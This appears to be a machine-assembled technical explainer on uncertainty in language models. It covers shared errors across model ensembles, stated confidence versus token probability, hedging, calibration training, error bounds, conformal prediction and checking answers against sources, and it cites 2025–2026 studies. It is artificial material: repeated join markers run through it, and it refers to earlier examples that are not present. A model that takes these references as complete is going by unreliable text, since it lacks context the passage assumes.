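If every model in a group answers a question wrongly, choosing among their answers cannot produce the right one. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses β for the share of such questions. The accuracy of a vote, or of a router that sends each question to one model, is therefore at most 1 − β.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, which makes β 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The best single model was right on 83.6%, so choosing a correct answer whenever at least one model gave one could have raised accuracy by about 11 points, to 94.8%. All 18 models tested on 63 hard programming problems failed the same five.

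Correlations between pairs of models can't reveal β. This example has three models and four questions in each of two sets.

| Question | Models that are wrong in set A | Models that are wrong in set B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | None |
| 2 | 1 only | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 2 only | 1 and 3 |
| 4 | 3 only | 2 and 3 |

In both sets, each model is wrong on two of the four questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so the errors of every pair have a correlation of zero. But β is 25% in set A and 0 in set B. A low β also doesn't make voting accurate. Perfect selection would answer every question in set B correctly, yet a majority vote is right on only one, compared with three in set A.

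When Chen estimated β for MATH-500 from the pairwise correlations, standard statistical models gave 2.1% to 2.3%, less than half the true figure. The estimates were accurate for two language models and got worse as more were added. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 17 questions that every language model got wrong.

On each of 79 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond, at least one model chose the right option. When Chen removed the options and asked for a written answer, every model got the same ten questions wrong (12.7%). With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will usually pick the right letter by luck. A developer who measures β on multiple-choice questions will therefore probably underestimate it for a system that writes its own answers.

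Even when one of the models is right, the system has to identify which one. Chen tried four routers on a group of 15 models where perfect selection would have gained 4.4 points over the best model. None reliably beat the best model. One router, GPT-5-mini with a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the best single model.

### Does it help to choose different model families?

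A natural response is to pair models from different developers. The table gives the average correlation between two models' errors for pairs from the same family and pairs from different families. The first row is from Kohli, the next two from Chen, and the last from Gorbett and colleagues.

| Task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Mixed school, science and mathematics questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
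| MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| True or false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

In every row, models from different families had less correlated errors than models from the same family, but the difference was at most 0.10. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's results were all from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between families.

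Gorbett and colleagues also measured how the lower correlation affects false agreement. They tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets covering simple facts, popular misconceptions, reading comprehension, relations between sentences, and film reviews.

The researchers measured each model's verdict on a claim in two ways. They asked the model whether the claim was true and recorded the probability it gave to "Yes". They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on labelled claims to predict from the model's internal state whether a claim was true.

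With both methods set to accept the same share of claims, two models jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims by their written verdicts and 9.1% by their probes. According to the formula, most of the improvement came from chance overlap, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4% because the probes were more accurate. The part due to correlation barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%.

Pairing models from different families made little difference to false agreement. With one type of probe, false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another, it was 8.4% within and 8.9% across, even though the correlation again fell. Part of the reason is that two of the five families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. But even without them, pairing across families reduced false agreement by at most about one percentage point.

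Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer will learn much more by measuring the accuracy and shared errors of specific pairs than by picking models from two companies.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement usually takes labelled claims, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to establish a minimum rate without them. They pair each claim with an opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", so that exactly one of the two is true. They then ask two models about each claim separately. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. The share of pairs where this happens is called the consistency floor, and the false-agreement rate can't be lower.

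Suppose two models see 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim. The floor is 6% and the false-agreement rate is 10%. In the other four, both accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip. A shared flip contains no contradiction.

Two models trained before September 2022, when Kazakhstan's capital was renamed from Nur-Sultan to Astana, would make a shared flip on the capital's name. Both would accept the claim that it is Nur-Sultan and reject the negation. The same answers would be right if the truth values of the two claims were swapped, so no calculation from the answers alone can distinguish a shared flip from a shared right answer. The method therefore gives no useful upper limit on shared error.

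A model that contradicts itself less often has a lower floor, even if its error rate stays the same, so the floor captures less of the false agreement. Across four datasets, the floor captured 30% to 78% of the false agreement between written verdicts, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to answer "Yes". For probes, which the researchers had trained on both claims in each pair, it captured 5% to 77%.

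On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted in their written verdicts were false, but the floor alone could establish only 2% to 11%. The guarantee also fails if a pair is badly made. For example, "Metformin is a suitable treatment for type 2 diabetes" and "Sulfonylureas are a suitable treatment for type 2 diabetes" can both be true, so accepting both is not an error.

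The floor gives an error rate but doesn't identify which claims are false. To find those, the researchers ranked the claims that both probes accepted by how close each probe came to rejecting them. In the tenth of claims with the narrowest margins, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the claims that both accepted. Ranking by the better probe's margin alone worked slightly better, so the second model did not help here.

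### What a second model adds

A group of models with similar accuracy but different errors can outperform repeated samples from the best one. Chen compared these approaches using six models of roughly equal accuracy. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between samples from the same model and 0.42 between answers from different models. By the formula for effective votes, three samples from one model count as about 1.2 independent votes, and answers from three models count as about 1.6. The mixed group was more accurate by 2.7 percentage points on average, and it was more accurate in all 60 ways of dividing the samples. On MATH-500, where different models' errors were more correlated, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

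Agreement between different models is better evidence only if the models are similarly accurate. Chen tested every group of three from 15 models of mixed quality, and on the harder questions a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member. Two weaker models that make the same mistake can outvote a stronger one that is right.

Disagreement is often more useful than agreement. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. The table shows what happens as the correlation between their errors rises.

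| Correlation | How often they agree | Chance the shared answer is right | Chance either model is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 94% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 81% | 87% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 82% | 50% |

A higher correlation between the models' errors makes agreement weaker evidence and disagreement less common. But when the models disagree, each is still only 50% likely to be right, so disagreement is as strong a warning as before.

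Kohli's results show both effects. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous answers. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. Unanimity multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 3.9, compared with 1.1 to 2.3 for the single-model agreement checks in the earlier table. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and unanimity among nine models is a strict standard, met by fewer than a third of the pairs.

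In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, disagreement between two probes exposed about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors on false claims. Checking only for disagreement would have missed the rest.

A second model is least useful when both models receive the same faulty input, such as the old dosing table in the earlier example. The second model would have to find its own source for its check to be more independent.

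## What a model's own statement of confidence tracks

For many commercial models, stated confidence is the only uncertainty score a developer can get without repeated sampling, because the supplier hides the token probabilities.

A developer can ask for the model's confidence along with its answer, or show the model its answer in a second prompt and ask how likely it is to be correct. The model can reply with a number from 0 to 100 or a label from a fixed scale. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, used both formats, with ten labels from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

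The confidence that models state tends to cluster near the top of the scale. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per mathematics question from each of three open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and stated confidence clustered near the top for wrong answers too.

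### Confidence and the decision to commit

Kumaran's three-step experiment tests stated confidence as a predictor of whether the model will later give or withhold its answer, rather than of whether the answer is correct.

1. The model answers a question.
2. A separate prompt shows the model the question and its answer, and asks for its confidence. It doesn't mention that a decision will follow.
3. Another prompt shows the question and answer again, without the stated confidence. The model must either commit, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstain, which replaces it with "I don't know".

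The first four models answered without step-by-step reasoning. For comparison, Kumaran took the probability each model gave to its chosen option and rescaled it to match accuracy on separate graded questions. The table gives the results on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that Kumaran converted to four-option multiple choice. Each figure is an AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Stated confidence: right or wrong | Stated confidence: commit or abstain | Token probability: right or wrong | Token probability: commit or abstain |
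|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Confidence stated on the labelled scale was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it predicted the later decision fairly well. Token probabilities identified right answers better than stated confidence did in every row. For Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, token probabilities also predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness, so the contrast between the two measures is weaker for those models.

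Kumaran defines the decision–truth gap as the second AUROC minus the first. For stated confidence, the gap averaged 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and scale, including four reasoning models. For token probabilities, the average gap over 23 combinations was indistinguishable from zero.

A model's decision to abstain depends on more than whether its answer is correct. The standard prompt warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 72% of the SimpleQA questions with this warning and on 35% without it. Its answers were the same in both cases, and 64% of them were right.

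### Why a threshold could produce the gap

A gap between the two AUROCs doesn't by itself show that stated confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model states 80% confidence for half of its answers and 40% for the other half, and both figures are perfectly calibrated. If it commits only to answers above 50%, its confidence predicts whether it commits with an AUROC of 1. But some of the 80% answers are wrong and some of the 40% answers are right, so the AUROC for correctness is only 0.71. Calibrated confidence therefore produces a gap of 0.29 in this example, larger than most of the gaps Kumaran measured.

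To test this explanation, Kumaran fitted a regression line predicting stated confidence from token probability, for each of the first four models on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, and subtracted the prediction from the stated confidence. This removes the part of stated confidence that token probability can account for. The remainder is positive when the model states more confidence than its token probability would suggest. If the remainder held further evidence about the answer, it should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

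When Kumaran removed token probability from stated confidence on the labelled scale, the remainder had a median AUROC of 0.49 for correctness and 0.64 for the model's decision whether to commit to its answer. So if two answers had the same token probability but the model stated 95% for one and 75% for the other, it was more likely to commit to the first, even though that answer was no more likely to be right. When Kumaran instead removed stated confidence from token probability, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

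Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither outcome. That is true only if the noise affects the stated number and not the decision. If the model applied its threshold to the noisy estimate, an estimate that happened to be too high would both raise the stated confidence and make the model commit, which would produce the same pattern. The test therefore can't establish that the remainder is a separate "readiness to commit". It does show that stated confidence and the decision share something that is not evidence of correctness, which is what matters to a user who wants to know whether an answer is right.

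Measurements inside Gemma 4 support a shared source. A classifier was trained on the model's internal state just after its answer, before the model had seen the prompt about committing. It predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. The evidence from reasoning models is weaker, because they have usually chosen an answer before they write the final option, which makes their token probabilities a poor measure of the support for that answer. In four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them, stated confidence ranked a reasoning model's answers better than token probability did.

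### More confidence in an answer labelled as its own

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested whether stated confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. The researchers asked six open models for their confidence in each of the four options, one at a time, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. In one version the option appeared in the conversation as the model's own reply, and in the other as part of the user's message.

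On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer was presented as their own, depending on whether the researchers measured confidence with P(True), a percentage or a verbal scale. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, at 8 to 22 points. An answer's chance of being right doesn't depend on who is said to have given it, so at least one of the two confidence scores for the same answer must be wrong.

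The totals were also impossible as probabilities, which must add up to 100% because exactly one of the four options is right. The models' confidence added up to between about 198% and 315% when the options appeared as their own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. A total of 200% means an average confidence of 50% per option, when only 25% of the options are right.

One possible defence of these numbers is that each prompt implies the model chose a different option, and if a model is usually right, its choice is evidence for that option. Someone who knew only that a model was right 80% of the time could reasonably put 80% on whatever it answered, and four such estimates would total 320%. But the researchers had inserted the answers, so the implied choice was false for at least three of the four options. Confidence formed this way would also only repeat the model's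 general accuracy, so it couldn't warn a user about a particular bad answer.

One way to improve calibration is to present the model's answer as the user's when asking the model how confident it is. On MMLU, this reduced calibration error by an average of 10 to 26 points, depending on the method. But the totals above 100% show that it doesn't remove the overconfidence.

### Hedging words

Most users never ask a model for a confidence score and see only whether it writes "I think" or "probably". *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 142 factual questions, asking each question once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters coded the hedging in the replies.

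The models gave 75% of their wrong answers and 89% of their right answers without a hedge, so an unhedged answer's odds of being right were only about 1.2 times the odds for all answers. That factor is near the bottom of the range for the agreement checks described earlier. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, and hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.56. When a question lacked its key detail, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. They were wrong on 52% of the questions they answered, yet they hedged those wrong answers about as rarely as wrong answers to complete questions. The prompt asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging.

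A model might still use hedges consistently in its own way, so that a developer could learn what each phrase means. Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026). For each phrase, they measured how often the model's other samples did not contradict the sentence containing it. A phrase's average predicted this rate for new sentences in the same dataset, with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16. On a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29.

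The phrases kept roughly the same order from one dataset to another, but much of this came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. Their measure is based on agreement, so it also misses consistent errors.

### What training can improve

Developers can train models to state confidence more accurately. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) sampled several answers from a model to each training question and measured how often they agreed. They looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to state that share as its confidence.

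Another approach uses reinforcement learning. One method, from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), gives a response the reward

R = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 costs it an average of 0.21 and stating 0.95 costs it 0.27, so honesty pays. But a model that almost never states a low confidence gets few chances to learn that a low number would have earned more. Wang and colleagues therefore add a stage before reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on examples spread evenly across the scale.

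The table shows both approaches. The first six rows are Steyvers and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1 mini after training on three question sets together, and the last two are Wang and colleagues' averages for Qwen3-8B.

| Test questions | Same kind as in training? | AUROC before and after | Calibration error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | Yes | 0.53, 0.77 | 0.75, 0.06 |
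| MMLU-Pro | Yes | 0.52, 0.67 | 0.61, 0.04 |
| Trivia | Yes | 0.75, 0.86 | 0.42, 0.08 |
| Medical | No | 0.71, 0.75 | 0.23, 0.18 |
| Legal | No | 0.58, 0.63 | 0.33, 0.20 |
| Common misconceptions | No | 0.67, 0.73 | 0.10, 0.18 |
| Mathematics | Yes | 0.72, 0.86 | 0.34, 0.09 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | No | 0.66, 0.71 | 0.47, 0.18 |

Training improved the ranking everywhere, but by much less on unfamiliar subjects. Calibration error on those subjects stayed at about 0.18 to 0.20, and it rose on common misconceptions. Steyvers and colleagues also found that training a model to rate single answers did not make it better at judging which of two questions it was more likely to get right. Training on both tasks raised GPT-4.1 mini's AUROC on the medical questions to 0.79, but left Llama 3.1 70B worse at the comparisons than training on comparisons alone did.

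Good calibration required the grades. When Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini to state its raw agreement rate instead, its confidence ranked answers about as well, but calibration error on the three familiar sets was 0.25 to 0.40. Even with grades, their method gives wrong and right answers the same target if their agreement rates are the same, so an error the model makes consistently gets a high target. Wang and colleagues avoid this by basing half of each target on whether the response was right and half on the model's success rate for the question. If the model always gets a question wrong, the target is zero.

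*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that some incoherence remains after training, and models may still give high confidence to several contradictory answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) adds that people may trust a well-calibrated model more readily, so its remaining errors on unfamiliar questions could do more harm than the same errors from an obviously overconfident model.

### What a high stated confidence certifies

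A high stated confidence is fairly good evidence that the model would give its answer rather than withhold it. How well it indicates that the answer is right varies greatly between models. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash's stated confidence ranked its answers on MMLU-Pro fairly well. On science and mathematics questions from the same benchmark, Kumaran obtained usable confidence values from Gemma 4 31B for 296 answers. The model stated a confidence of 100 for 292 of them, but only 60% of the 296 answers were right.

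A user who sees a confidence of "100" can't tell from the number which kind of model produced it. To find out, someone has to ask the model a sample of questions of the same kind, use the same prompt to get its confidence, and grade the answers.

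## How to attach an error rate to a score

To turn an uncertainty score into a statement about correctness, someone has to check a sample of answers against an outside standard, such as a laboratory result, the text of a statute or the verdict of a panel of doctors. This works with any kind of score, including stated confidence, because the checked answers show how often answers with a given score are correct, which the score alone does not.

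### Calibration on local cases

The earlier Bayes' rule example needed the model's accuracy and two other rates to calculate the chance that an answer with a low uncertainty score is right. A hospital can measure that chance directly in four steps.

1. **Sample.** Draw cases at random from those the system actually handles, including the unusual and badly worded ones.
2. **Grade.** Have qualified people mark each answer right or wrong without seeing its score, which could influence them.
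3. **Group.** Sort the answers into bands by score, using limits chosen before the grading.
4. **Report.** Give the share of wrong answers in each band, with an interval that allows for chance.

Suppose a hospital grades 350 answers and gets these results.

| Uncertainty score | Answers graded | Wrong | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 10 | 5% | 2.4% to 9.0% |
| Middle | 100 | 20 | 20% | 12.7% to 29.2% |
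| High | 50 | 25 | 50% | 35.5% to 64.5% |

The score clearly separates the bands, but 5% is only the hospital's estimate of the error rate in the low band. Another 200 answers might easily have contained six errors or fifteen.

The intervals come from the Clopper–Pearson method, which Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, apply to language models. For a hospital that cares only about the worst case, they use a one-sided upper limit. If w of m answers are wrong, the limit at confidence 1 − δ is

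R = BetaInv(1 − δ; w + 1, m − w),

where BetaInv is the inverse of the beta distribution's cumulative function. R is the error rate at which a sample of m answers would contain w or fewer errors with a probability of only δ. For 10 errors in 200 answers, the 95% limit is 8.3%.

When the sample contains no errors, the formula reduces to R = 1 − δ^(1/m). A sample of 200 answers with no errors therefore still allows an error rate of about 1.5%. To bring the limit below 1%, the hospital would need 299 graded answers with no errors.

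The sample has to come from the kind of questions the score will be used on, because the same threshold can leave different error rates on different kinds. Hobelsberger and colleagues accepted only answers from Llama 3.2 3B that scored above 0.8 on a measure combining sequence probability with agreement. Of the accepted answers, 4% were wrong on questions about a supplied passage and 13% on trivia. They had rescaled the score separately for each set of questions, which may explain part of the difference.

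A hospital can also set the error rate it will tolerate first, then look for a threshold that meets it. Wang and colleagues choose the loosest threshold for which the upper limit on the error rate stays below the target. The low band above would meet a target of 10% but not one of 5%, even though its observed error rate is exactly 5%.

Trying many thresholds on the same graded answers makes it more likely that one will look safe by luck. *I-CALM* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the permitted failure probability δ among the thresholds. If the hospital tries 20 thresholds, the upper limit on the error rate for one with no errors in 200 answers rises from 1.5% to about 3%.

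### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is another way to use graded examples. It produces a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the standard procedure.

Suppose a developer is working with multiple-choice questions and a target of 95%. The developer collects a calibration set of n questions with known answers that the model did not see in training. For each question, the developer calculates a conformal score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option, so a higher score means a worse prediction.

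The developer then sorts these scores and takes the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest. Here α is the permitted failure rate, 0.05, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 questions, the position is 100 × 0.95, so the threshold q is the 95th smallest score. For a new question, the set contains every option whose score would be at most q:

C(x) = { y : 1 − p(y | x) ≤ q }.

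If q is 0.93, the set keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.07. If a model assigns four options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, the set contains the first three.

The guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the right answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

where the upper bound assumes no ties. The reason is simple. If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to occupy any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, and whenever it is, the set contains the right answer. The argument makes no assumption about how good the model is. It requires only that the new case and the calibration cases be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

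A poor model satisfies the guarantee by producing large sets. Suppose the model gives the right option a probability below 0.01 on 8% of the calibration questions. A 95% guarantee then requires a q above 0.99, so the sets have to include options that the model rates as almost impossible. The graded answers reveal the model's confident errors, but the sets may be too large to use.

The guarantee is that the sets contain the right answer 95% of the time on average, not that the model's top answer is right that often. More than 5% of the sets with only one option may be wrong, because larger sets can be right more often and raise the average. A doctor who must act on a single answer needs the error rate among accepted answers, which the method from *COIN* bounds.

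The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so the coverage from any particular set will be somewhat higher or lower. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, the actual coverage will usually be between 88% and 92%.

Written answers have no fixed list of options, so Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split each answer into claims and delete those whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. For each calibration question, they find how strict the threshold must be for all the remaining claims to be correct. They then choose a threshold strict enough for the desired share of questions. On biographies written by GPT-4, this raised the share of outputs with no false claim from 30% to 80% while keeping most of the claims.

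Other models lose far more correct claims. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, applied a filter of this type to Gemma 3 12B with a target of 80%. The filter deleted 81% of the correct claims and kept fewer than five claims per answer on average. Deleting every claim would also satisfy the guarantee, because an empty answer contains no errors.

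### A 95% guarantee for two groups

The guarantee holds on average, and a small group of patients can do much worse without changing the average. In an invented example, a hospital's system handles 1,000 cases.

| Patients | Cases | Sets that contain the right answer | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common conditions | 900 | 891 | 99% |
| Rare conditions | 100 | 59 | 59% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

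The hospital could truthfully report 95% coverage to a patient with a rare condition, for whom the figure is 59%.

Rubashevskii and colleagues found smaller gaps of the same kind in real data. They set one threshold for Gemma's answers on eight subjects, aiming for 80% of the filtered answers to be free of errors. The actual share was 88% for films but only 65% for artworks.

Setting a separate threshold for each subject brought all eight to between 79% and 81%. This requires enough graded cases from every group, and there are few for rare conditions. Rubashevskii and colleagues also trained a small network to adjust the threshold to the wording of each prompt. That brought the subjects to between 78% and 81% without using subject labels, although the results varied more across splits of the data.

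Angelopoulos and Bates explain that no method can extend the guarantee to every individual case without further assumptions. A patient belongs to many groups at once, by age, illness and medication, and the hospital can check the guarantee only for the groups it thought to define.

### Changes that void a calibration

Both methods assume that new cases resemble the graded ones. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, measured what happens when this assumption fails. They calibrated 16 open models on one academic subject and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Every model's coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several models missed the target on more than half.

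Lin and colleagues reduced the problem by giving more weight to calibration questions that resembled the new ones. Their method needs a batch of new questions but not their answers. Coverage improved for all the models, though the prediction sets were modestly larger. The method can't help much if similar questions have very different scores, or if the calibration set contains nothing like the new cases.

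The model's settings matter as much as the questions. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models on the same questions while varying the temperature and the quantization, a way of storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. On MMLU-Pro, coverage was 90% when the models were calibrated and run with identical settings. When the models ran at a temperature of 0.5 with strong quantization but the calibration came from other settings, coverage averaged 64% and fell to 51% with the worst choice of calibration settings.

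The earlier example of Australia's capital shows how this can happen. Suppose calibration at temperature 1 gives a rule that keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.1. The set then contains both Canberra, at 0.8, and Sydney, at 0.19. At a temperature of 0.5, Sydney's probability falls to about 0.05, so the rule excludes it. The set still contains the right answer here, but on questions where the model's second choice is right, excluding that choice removes the right answer.

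On a text-classification task, coverage fell for some models and rose above the target for others. Doula and Mühlhäuser restored the target coverage in nearly every case by using the largest threshold from all 12 combinations of settings, but this made the prediction sets larger.

Text added to the prompt can have a similar effect. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) gave models the same questions along with wrong answers that other models unanimously endorsed. Coverage fell from 90% to 74% overall, and from 87% to 47% on questions where the model had low confidence. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) added plausible false claims to the outputs of systems that look up documents, and the filtered answers missed their accuracy target.

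Some of these failures can be detected without new grades. A conformal set can be empty if no option reaches the threshold, and with a 90% target this should happen at most 10% of the time. When *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) moved models from one dataset to another, 96% to 100% of the sets were empty. Standard detectors signalled a change in all eight prediction tasks in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), but the strength of the signal gave almost no indication of how far coverage fell.

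An answer can also become wrong without any change in its score, as when a capital is renamed or a new medical guideline is issued. A hospital can detect this only by grading new samples, which it should do at regular intervals and after any change to the model, prompt, settings, documents or types of patient. If a supplier can replace the model without notice, the hospital can't know whether its calibration still applies.

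### Training a score to follow correctness

A developer can also train a program to convert each score into a probability that the answer is correct, instead of sorting scores into bands. Srey and colleagues call their version truth anchoring. The program takes a single uncertainty score as input, and training penalises it for giving a low probability to the grade the answer received. As the earlier example of Gemma 2 9B showed, the conversion can make a score useful even when it tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, but it can't add information that the score lacks.

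The usual benefit is better calibration. The table shows the calibration error on Ministral 3 8B's answers, averaged over ten scores. The last column gives the range for conversions trained on one of the other two sets.

| Test questions | Raw scores | Trained on the same set | Trained on another set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| School science | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.13 to 0.19 |
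| Rarely mentioned people and things | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.17 to 0.26 |

On an unfamiliar set, the conversion always beat the raw scores on average, but lost between about a seventh and nearly two thirds of its advantage. Ranking was less reliable. A conversion trained on science questions made the probabilities on rare subjects more accurate but lowered the average AUROC from 0.77 to 0.71, which means wrong answers became harder to pick out.

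One experiment shows why a developer should look at both calibration error and AUROC. When Srey and colleagues corrupted half the grades for the science questions, training still reduced calibration error by 0.22, close to the 0.27 reduction with clean grades. But AUROC fell by 0.15, probably because the converted scores had moved toward the average accuracy.

Truth anchoring also can't separate a consistent error from a well-known fact when both have the same score. If 20% of the answers with zero entropy are wrong, the best possible conversion gives all of them a 0.8 probability of being correct. That is accurate for the group, and much better than reading zero entropy as certainty, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong. Srey and colleagues also warn against using the method on open-ended tasks without a clear right answer.

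### Checking the answer against a source

A doctor might learn from calibration that 5% of answers like this one are wrong. Looking up this particular answer can show whether it is one of them. To do this, a checker splits the answer into claims, finds a source for each, and decides whether the source supports the claim.

Whether a source supports a claim does not depend on how consistently the model repeats it. A current atlas contradicts "Nur-Sultan" as the capital of Kazakhstan even if the model gives that answer every time. A current diabetes guideline supports both metformin and sulfonylureas, even if the model alternates between them and its answers therefore have high entropy.

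A source check can also fail. The source may be out of date, as with the old dosing table, or it may not address the claim, which leaves the claim unconfirmed rather than false. It may also support a general statement that doesn't apply to the patient. For example, a guideline can confirm that metformin treats type 2 diabetes without showing that the drug is safe for someone with failing kidneys.

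If a language model does the checking, its verdicts need calibration too. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared GPT-4o's factual grades with human judgements on 40 claims. GPT-4o's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, was 0.90, and most of the disagreements were correct claims that it had marked wrong. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sets an uncertainty threshold for a model judge as *COIN* does, using graded verdicts and a Clopper–Pearson limit.

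An uncertainty score and a source check work well together. Suppose 50 of 1,000 low-uncertainty answers are wrong, and a source check catches 40 of them while wrongly rejecting 5% of the right answers. About 912 answers pass, and 10 of those are wrong, so the error rate falls from 5% to 1.1%. The hospital has to measure the catch rate on low-uncertainty errors specifically, because a checker trained on similar text may accept the same mistakes.

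### When the standard is expert opinion

Someone has to decide which answers count as right. Mohri and Hashimoto note that their guarantee works with any judge of whether a reference supports a claim, including experts, crowd workers and automated fact checkers. The guarantee then applies to that judge's verdicts. In medicine and law, the judge is often a panel of experts, so a 5% error rate means the panel disagreed with 5% of the answers.

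Suppose the panel is wrong on 4% of these questions. The model's real error rate could then be anywhere from 1% to 9%. It is 1% if all the panel's mistakes were on questions where the model disagreed and was right. It is 9% if the model was wrong in every disagreement and also repeated all the panel's mistakes. The higher end is a serious possibility, because models learn from the same textbooks and guidelines the experts trained on. Experts who rely on the same evidence can agree on a wrong answer, just as models can.

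Expert opinion is good enough for grading answers about accepted practice. If a doctor asks what the current guideline recommends, specialists who know the guideline can grade the answer and settle disagreements by checking its text. Expert opinion is also a reasonable standard when the system replaces a consultation with the same kind of expert, since the patient would otherwise have received that expert's opinion. For many treatment decisions, no better standard exists at the time the doctor has to choose.

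If later events reveal the answer to a question, they can show where the experts were wrong. A biopsy can confirm or refute a diagnosis, and a court's ruling can test a lawyer's prediction. But usually only some cases have such outcomes. Doctors order biopsies mainly for patients who already look ill, and many legal disputes settle before a ruling. An error rate based on the cases with known outcomes may not apply to the rest.

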